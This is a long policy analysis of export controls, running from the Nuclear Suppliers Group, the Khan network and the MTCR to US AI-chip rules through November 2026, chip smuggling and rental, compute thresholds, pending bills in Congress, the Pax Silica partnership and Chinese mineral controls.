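On 6 September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group's 45 members exempted India from the full-inspection rule. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested weapons again in 1998. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, called the decision a serious blow to the system. Its defenders noted that India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. Squassoni's objection seems stronger, because the group was formed in response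 to an earlier Indian test, and the exemption showed other states that a buyer with powerful friends might escape the rules. China later blocked India's application to join the group, which required consensus.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was responsible for the most damaging evasion of nuclear export controls, first as a buyer and later as a supplier. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts.

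Suppliers would have refused to sell Pakistan a complete enrichment plant, so its agents ordered valves, special steel and electrical equipment separately from European companies. Many of these goods were not on any export-control list. Britain restricted exports of inverters, which are vital for controlling a centrifuge's speed, only after a shipment had left in 1978. Pakistan then bought components to build its own inverters, and by the mid-1980s it could make weapons-grade uranium.

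From 1987 Khan and his associates sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran. They later supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges and agreed to provide Libya with a whole enrichment plant and a bomb design. By then the business had moved beyond the supplier group's reach. A Malaysian factory made parts for Libya that were supposedly for the oil and gas industry, and traders in Dubai shipped them. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates was a member. But some of Khan's partners worked in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa, which were members.

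American and British intelligence agencies exposed Khan's network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

The three countries that bought uranium enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan had very different results. Libya spent around $100 million and apparently enriched no uranium. Iran announced its first enrichment in 2006, 19 years after its first purchase. North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant in 2010. Export controls probably made all three programmes slower and more expensive by forcing the buyers to use middlemen and accept faulty parts, but Iran and North Korea still succeeded in enriching uranium.

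### Missiles: 300 kilometres, 500 kilograms

Seven Western countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to keep other states from acquiring missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. Members normally refuse to export any missile or drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and never export factories to make them. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), 500 kilograms was the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was the strategic range in the smallest regions where negotiators thought a nuclear war likely. Officials also have to consider whether a missile could fly farther with a lighter load, as one that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres could. In 1993 the members extended the rules to smaller missiles that a buyer meant to use for chemical or biological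 weapons.

Spector credits diplomacy based on these limits with a series of successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile project in 1990. Taiwan, Brazil and South Africa gave up missile or rocket programmes, several East European states scrapped old Soviet missiles, and Libya agreed in 2003 to do the same.

He concedes that outside events helped in nearly every case. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu gives them more weight in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, published in Arms Control Today. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had new governments and faced less danger in their regions, Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year from the United States, and Iraq left Condor to build its own missiles. Taiwan and South Korea went on to develop cruise missiles. The two explanations are compatible, because the embargo made missiles more expensive when several governments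 had less reason to want them, and the United States would support some states' membership only if they ended their missile programmes.

Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India all expanded their missile forces. In India, the embargo became an argument for self-reliance. In 1993 Russia, under American pressure, withdrew from a deal to teach India how to make cryogenic rocket engines, and India did not successfully fly its own until 2014. This delayed India's space programme by about 20 years but hardly slowed its missile development, because cryogenic fuel suits satellite launchers better than weapons.

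### What success meant, and what it depended on

| Group | Strongest result | Clearest failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Probable delay in goods needed in bulk | Espionage, and single machines such as Toshiba's |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Early warning through shared refusals; a list that many outsiders also use | No agreed controls on the newest technologies since 2022 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Denial of uninspected reactors and fuel to most states; delay and higher costs for others | The Khan network |
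| Missile Technology Control Regime | Higher costs, which helped diplomats end several programmes | Five programmes that kept growing |

Export controls kept products from rivals longest when few countries could make them and nobody could assemble them from ordinary parts, as with power reactors. Controls were hopeless for mass-market goods, and by 1987 the National Academies panel considered some personal computers and memory chips too common to control. There are far fewer leading suppliers of AI chips, memory and lithography machines today than there were computer makers in the 1980s, so governments start with an advantage. But they also face a buyer whose industry learns faster than the Soviet Union's did.

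CoCom was weakly organised, but its members' shared fear did much to make up for this. It had no legal basis, and French officials complained that it was a relic of the Cold War, but no member questioned the ban on selling weapons to the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement is better documented, but its members agree much less about which countries are threats. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has a similar problem. SIPRI (2022) reports that consensus there became even harder to reach after one member invaded another, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that missiles and drones, once disreputable, are now widely available weapons of choice.

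Long lists weakened controls because they used up officials' time and allies' patience. US law required the Commerce Department to drop American controls on goods that buyers could easily get elsewhere. In four years, it completed 20 assessments and made only three preliminary decisions to drop controls, partly because the Defense Department objected. The panel asked the Defense Department why it still controlled some low-level products and received no answer.

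Even a good control list fails if governments do not enforce it at home. In 2002, Iraq told the United Nations that nine American companies, seven British and one French had supplied it with missile technology. All three countries were founding members of the missile group. China promised to stop missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, yet Chinese firms kept supplying Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. American officials mostly blamed weak enforcement rather than deliberate policy. Two months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to control exports that could help anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Twenty years later, CSIS counted fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict export controls and nearly 150 with weak oversight.

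## What have the export controls on AI chips achieved?

The United States announced its controls on AI chips alone in October 2022, outside these supplier groups, and then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chip-making machines too. Since then it has tightened its rules twice, written a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced, and allowed some advanced chips to go to China. Last month it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy.

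### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rule covered advanced AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and foreign products that depend on American technology. It applied to all of China's industry, not just its armed forces. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" lets the armed forces use the best commercial AI, so Washington could not hold back the military without also holding back commercial AI.

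Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed an export licence only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and sold them legally to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two flaws in this rule. Chipmakers could understate connection speeds or leave them adjustable after sale, and developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which runs the controls within the Commerce Department, issued a stricter rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which the European Union has since copied. According to the Institute for Progress, the H100 exceeds the TPP threshold almost tenfold.

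American allies have also restricted exports of chip-making machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In September 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, two months after Japan did the same for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. When Washington widened its own rules in December 2024, it exempted countries, such as these two, whose controls matched American aims, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. But China already had enough machines to make chips that surprised Washington. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, well past the 14-to-16-nanometre level to which the United States had hoped to limit Chinese factories.

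In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A replacement took another 18 months.

Meanwhile Washington began to allow more sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and for similar or weaker chips. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican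 Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). If all of them were H200s, their combined computing power would match that of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year, and would nearly double the computing power Chinese companies already own.

However, approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The licensing was also careless in places. The Pentagon had linked some approved buyers to the Chinese military, and *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that one buyer's Beijing office appeared to be vacant.

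### The November 2026 rule, step by step

Until last month, the controls had a gap for rented computing. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the October 2023 rule barred exports of chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. A company in Shenzhen that was barred from buying an H100 could apparently still rent one in Malaysia.

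The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A chip exporter or a data-centre operator has to go through these steps:

1. Add up the TPP of the chips that restricted customers can use, at one data centre or at several that share their work as a single system. The rule applies above 12 million TPP, anywhere outside the United States.
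2. Check where each customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. The restricted places are Macau, China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts as Chinese.
3. Obtain proof. The exporter must collect the data centre's records of its own customer checks, including who owns each customer. If the data centre cannot or will not supply them, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use.
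4. Apply for a licence, which the bureau will consider case by case. An operator that starts serving restricted customers later also needs one, even if somebody else imported the chips. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027.

A separate licence requirement covers any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The US government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. With these additions, exporters need licences for about 45 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

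The bureau exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, from the limit on rented computing, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. The limit also apparently doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without a licence for the data centre, but it could not do so in Johor.

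The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it had lobbied Congress for legal power over remote access. Congress has not passed such a law. The bureau now says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has invited violators to report themselves. A data-centre company that relied on the old advice would have a good case in court.

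The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department issued it and will decide on licences. According to Business Today, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed a crackdown on suspected chip smugglers that President Trump ordered in the same month. Lutnick may therefore be less committed to the policy than the officials who wrote it.

### What 12 million TPP allows

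An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $23 million. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to exceed the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy chips with a combined TPP of more than twice the threshold each year without a licence.

How much could a Chinese company train just below the line? An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 750 of them at 40% of top speed perform:

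750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

| Size of training run | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training | 39 days |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek-V3 used | 116 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, a common limit in other proposals | about 390 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit proposed | more than 100 years |

Developers who train with 8-bit numbers would need about half as long. So the threshold rules out renting enough compute to train a frontier model, but would allow a run the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-V3 two years ago every two to four months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of that size today should produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute in late 2024.

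A company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unrelated operators. The bureau would count these rentals as linked if the company combined them for one large training run, but the company could still use them separately to test new methods, generate training data or serve customers. The rule is thus much stricter about large training runs than about the other work that keeps an AI company competitive.

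### Smuggled chips

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026). Last year investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors have also charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with sending $510 million worth of servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia. The smugglers allegedly set out dummy servers for American inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from real ones. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) puts the value at "billions of dollars" in what appears to be the same case.

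Taiwan charged several people in August with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 940 servers. If each held eight chips, as many do, that would be about 7,500 chips, or under 1% of the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own openly. But prosecutions cover only the smugglers who were caught, and the total is very uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

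The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It joined Nvidia's partner programme in 2023, and a former executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China, and Washington has blacklisted it and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned Huang last year, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to bring charges. Singapore's prime minister said the chips had never entered the country. He added that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want smugglers to use it as a conduit.

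Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that servers were too big to smuggle. On 3 December, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening.

Checks on buyers have been weak. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where the machines are and to accept inspections, but local sales staff often do the checking, even though their job is to sell. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. Nvidia now plans to require some data centres abroad to use its location-checking software, and to hire three compliance and security officers who will report to Jensen Huang. American law has no force inside China, and public records show universities and research institutes there buying restricted Nvidia chips as recently as November.

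### Rented chips

Renting has probably given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling, because until last month renting seemed legal and needed no disguise. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese company, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global estimate quoted by The Korea Times. That figure includes capacity for ordinary online services, so it does not show how many AI chips the companies use.

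Some of the rented capacity went into leading models. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said this summer that Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the same reporters that Chinese developers were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

The November rule may change this quickly. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and intends to apply the new checks worldwide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The US government has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against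 countries that tolerate evasion. But the chips already installed in Johor will stay there, and a few American officials must work out who rents them.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Huawei is catching up faster than it had planned. In September it announced that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. Fund manager Stephen Wu says that using more, slower chips costs Chinese companies more and takes more power, but that cheap electricity and state subsidies make it affordable. Electricity and subsidies don't solve Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, however.

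The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to measure than the gap between their chips. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Scher and colleagues estimated a gap of about six months in 2025. More recently, in September, Trump claimed a gap of at least a year, but he gave no method and had reason to exaggerate. Comparisons of published models also miss the systems that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore between half a year and a little over a year, with little confidence in either end.

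### Do the controls buy time?

China has several times the electricity-generating capacity of the United States, and its developers can use the same public internet data as American developers, as well as state surveillance data. The Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls, argues that a shortage of chips is holding China back, and estimates that the United States has five times as much AI supercomputing capacity. Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership imply a wider gap, about 14 to 1 between five large American companies and all Chinese companies, but these figures leave out smuggled and rented chips.

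A fivefold advantage can be converted into time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, a country with a fifth of the compute reaches the same ability after:

log 5 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.5 years

The measured gap is about half that. Distillation probably explains some of the difference. Chinese companies can also read published research, and American companies spend much of their compute on serving customers. So the controls may have considerably slowed Chinese developers in building models from scratch, with less effect on what they could release.

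Critics argue that the controls created the rivals they were meant to hold back. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) said after Huawei released its new phone that the controls were clearly failing. Jensen Huang said last year that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only made them stronger abroad. He argues that Chinese companies would depend on American technology if they could buy it, and that bans force them to develop their own.

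The sales figures seem to support him. Chinese chipmakers had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, according to Mills, and Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022.

But a company's share falls as a direct result of forbidding it to sell its best products, and the fall doesn't show that Chinese factories produce more than they would have otherwise. Suppose that without controls China would have bought 5 million chips, 10% of them Chinese, and that with controls it buys 1 million, 41% of them Chinese. The domestic share has quadrupled, but domestic output has dropped from 500,000 to 410,000. The real figures are unknown, and Chinese output has probably grown, since the controls guarantee local makers a market. But measured by total computing power, Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's worldwide output.

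Nvidia's loss is also smaller than Huang's $50 billion figure suggests. China supplied 9% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026. TSMC cannot package chips fast enough to meet demand, so Nvidia can sell most of what it does not sell to China to other customers. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand, or if Huawei starts to win customers in other countries.

The H200 approvals combined the drawbacks of both policies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that they offered China more high-end compute than it would otherwise have had. They also left enough doubt about future supply that Chinese companies still had strong reason to invest in Huawei. If Huang's theory is right, dependence takes years of reliable sales, and Chinese buyers could not expect those after the US government banned Nvidia's H20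 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

### What data would decide it

Four kinds of evidence would help most.

- Chinese output of AI processors and high-bandwidth memory in each quarter since 2020. If controls speed up substitution, output should rise above its earlier trend after each new restriction.
- Huawei's orders from Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, while Washington was approving H200s. A sharp drop would support Huang, and steady orders would suggest that China wanted its own chips whatever America sold.
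- The number, type and location of the chips behind each leading Chinese model. If most were smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, a small gap between models would be evidence of poor enforcement, and Huawei could take little of the credit.
- The gap between models in the year after 17 February 2027, when data centres abroad must have licences to go on serving Chinese companies. If the gap widens, rented compute mattered a great deal.

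Chinese companies have no reason to publish most of this. Nvidia and the Commerce Department have some of the sales figures, and the new monthly reports will add more, but only for American-owned buyers in the five newly controlled countries. The February deadline is the best test of the four, because outsiders know the date in advance and can compare models published before and after it.

### The bills in Congress

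Congress may act before the results are known. Three bills on chip exports have reached the final version of the annual defence bill, and a fourth is still before the Senate.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block some other licences | In the final defence bill |
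| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking on some exported chips | In the final defence bill |
| Match Act | Restrict China's access to chip-making equipment | In the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department clear power over remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House on 12 January; the Senate has not voted |

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the 30-day review is in the version a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the 18-month ban. Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent the three bills needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to Scott's committee, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Both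 chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

The White House could still press for changes. Last year Nvidia and the administration got a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. It would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones. Nvidia has less influence in Congress now. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because it also funds the war with Iran.

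The three measures would cost some companies more than others. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so the Match Act could cost it more than the ban on Blackwell chips costs Nvidia. Beijing denounced the measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*) and could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

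A ban written into law would also limit what a president can offer in negotiations. Trump can now approve or refuse chip sales as relations with Xi change, and could in principle offer sales in exchange for Chinese restraint on AI. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, he would have to ask Congress before offering China Blackwell chips for at least the next year and a half.

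## Can partner countries secure the chip supply chain together?

The State Department worries that China will stop supplying minerals and parts to the United States and its allies. In response, it started Pax Silica (roughly "silicon peace"), a partnership of governments that want to build AI without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the partnership.

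### A declaration of intentions

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. There were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, and Paraguay became the 26th on 23 October (IANS, *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*, 2026). The State Department's list, reprinted in ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para "superinteligencia"* (2026), names 24 partner countries and the European Union, which signed in June. The United States brings the total to 26. Taiwan has endorsed the partnership without signing. France, Canada and Mexico are not on the list.

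The declaration commits its members to little. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called it non-binding, and its wording, as given in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, is cautious. The signatories "encourage" joint projects at every stage from minerals to frontier models, "seek" to build only data centres and cables free of control by countries of concern, and "intend" to cooperate on screening foreign investment. Their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

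On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, defining what they want to protect. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the text in Tulsa Today, "sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, power supplies, communications and digital platforms that AI supply chains rely on.

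A licensing officer could not apply this definition to a shipment, because each government can decide for itself what a "meaningful" advantage is. The EU's control list, by contrast, sets numerical thresholds for chips. An agreed definition still has some value, given that the diplomats in Geneva took three years to define an autonomous weapon.

The ten governments also resolved to set up working groups, and proposed five:

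- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The Netherlands, which has the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, was not among the ten, and Taiwan has signed neither text. On the day of the signing, the United States also released its rule on rented chips. Under that rule, exporters generally need an American licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

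### What the money amounts to

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it "intends, working with Congress" to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, factories and infrastructure, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The $250 million would buy roughly one extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Helberg said the money would join a consortium of investors, including SoftBank and the state-owned funds Temasek and Mubadala, with as much as $1 trillion under management (Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026)). That total covers everything these investors manage, so it doesn't indicate how much they will spend on chips.

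As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate grant of up to $50 million would pay for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that combines tamper-resistant shipping records with AI risk scores. The system could speed up legal trade and help customs officers find smuggled chips. Applications closed in August, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the grant.

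Helberg told an interviewer in June that he wanted "tangible projects", and mentioned a manufacturing course with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines (IANS's *AI security* (2026)). The zone would cover about 4,000 acres north of Manila. The Philippines has signed the declaration but, by mid-November, had not signed the framework agreement needed for the zone, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Officials expected to sign by the end of the year, despite protests that the zone could displace farmers and fishing communities.

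### Why members kept it loose

Pax Silica has no common list of goods that need a license, no penalty for a member that lets controlled technology through, and no rule for sharing supplies in a shortage. Several governments joined only because it requires so little of them.

In March 2026 France held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and the other governments put off the decision (Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* (2026)). Seven EU countries had reservations at that point, and the European Commission reassured them that the agreement carried no financial obligations (Agence Europe's *Pax Silica no new date for green light from EU27*). Some feared that Washington would use it to divide them. They relented on the terms that the initiative would not be legally binding or affect the EU's own export controls, and that the Commission would ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy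 advanced chips without restriction (Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* (2026)). The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the arrangement colonisation, and that the EU signed while promoting plans to depend less on foreign technology, including American technology.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed Pax Silica in Washington in June. On the same visit, he objected to the Match Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt American limits on chip-making machines. He warned against "cooperation by force", according to Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. If the act becomes law, Washington could compel allies to take steps that are voluntary under Pax Silica.

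India worries about depending too heavily on the United States. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, expects India to keep hedging, and thinks Washington should promise not to withdraw technology arbitrarily once a partner has adopted it. India has reason to want that promise, because the Biden administration's licensing system, since abandoned, would have put it in the second tier of buyers.

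China objects to the arrangement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. The State Department has said it does not aim to isolate any country. Neither declaration names China or sets criteria for "trusted" partners, which makes it hard for Washington to rebut the charge of exclusivity. But the members have a practical reason to cooperate, because China has already used its hold on minerals against several of them.

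### What China can withhold

| Chinese control | Begun | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
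| Licences for five more rare earths, related technology and some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The licences affect production even when China grants them, because factories have to wait. In May 2025 a shortage of rare-earth magnets stopped a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. Applicants must also tell Chinese officials who will use the material and for what, so the licensing office learns about buyers' supply chains. The June 2026 *EU Policy Brief* from SEMI Europe, an industry group, listed a further tightening of gallium and germanium exports among that month's developments.

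The October 2025 rule went much further because it covered goods made outside China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares its reach to that of American chip controls. A company in Germany that made magnets, or the metal targets used to coat chips, would have needed a Chinese licence to export them if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would also have decided case by case whether to license rare earths for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer, and for AI research with potential military uses. The foreign-goods part was due to start on 1 December 2025, but Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October.

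That truce is now close to expiring. On 9 November 2026, one day before the suspension of the October rule ran out, China extended it by two months without explaining the length (Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Two weeks later, it also extended the suspension of the ban on sales to the United States. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that the general licensing requirements and the ban on sales to American military users remain. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), only the second clause of the 2024 order is suspended. Beijing can therefore restore the ban without writing a new rule.

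Washington and Beijing are still negotiating over tariffs. In late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits China's mineral controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Both sides have seen the threat of mineral controls work, so Beijing is unlikely to give it up for good.

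### How a Dutch order stopped a Mexican car factory

Some of the most damaging chokepoints involve cheap goods. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple transistors and diodes, often worth a few cents each. It processes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of its chips go to China to be cut from the wafers, packaged and tested, mainly at its plant in Dongguan.

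On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. This covered Nexperia, whose owner, Wingtech, was already on the list. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Zhang. On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting its products.

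Within weeks, Honda stopped a car factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, although neither Honda nor Mexico was involved in the dispute. Carmakers cannot quickly replace even a cheap chip, because they must first test the substitute in each component. Nexperia's European managers then made the shortage worse by stopping wafer shipments to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit would not pay for them.

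Trump and Xi's truce allowed supplies to resume. China exempted exports for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but Nexperia's European and Chinese halves continued their dispute into 2026. A Dutch delegation attended the first Pax Silica summit three weeks after the suspension. The summit's declaration did not require members to warn one another before taking a step like Karremans's order, or to share scarce parts afterwards.

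### Ninety days of oil

Governments have built a working defence against a supply cut-off before. In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped sales to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel. Importing countries bid against one another for the remaining oil, and its price roughly quadrupled by January. In November 1974, 16 of them signed the treaty that set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members that are net oil importers must now hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

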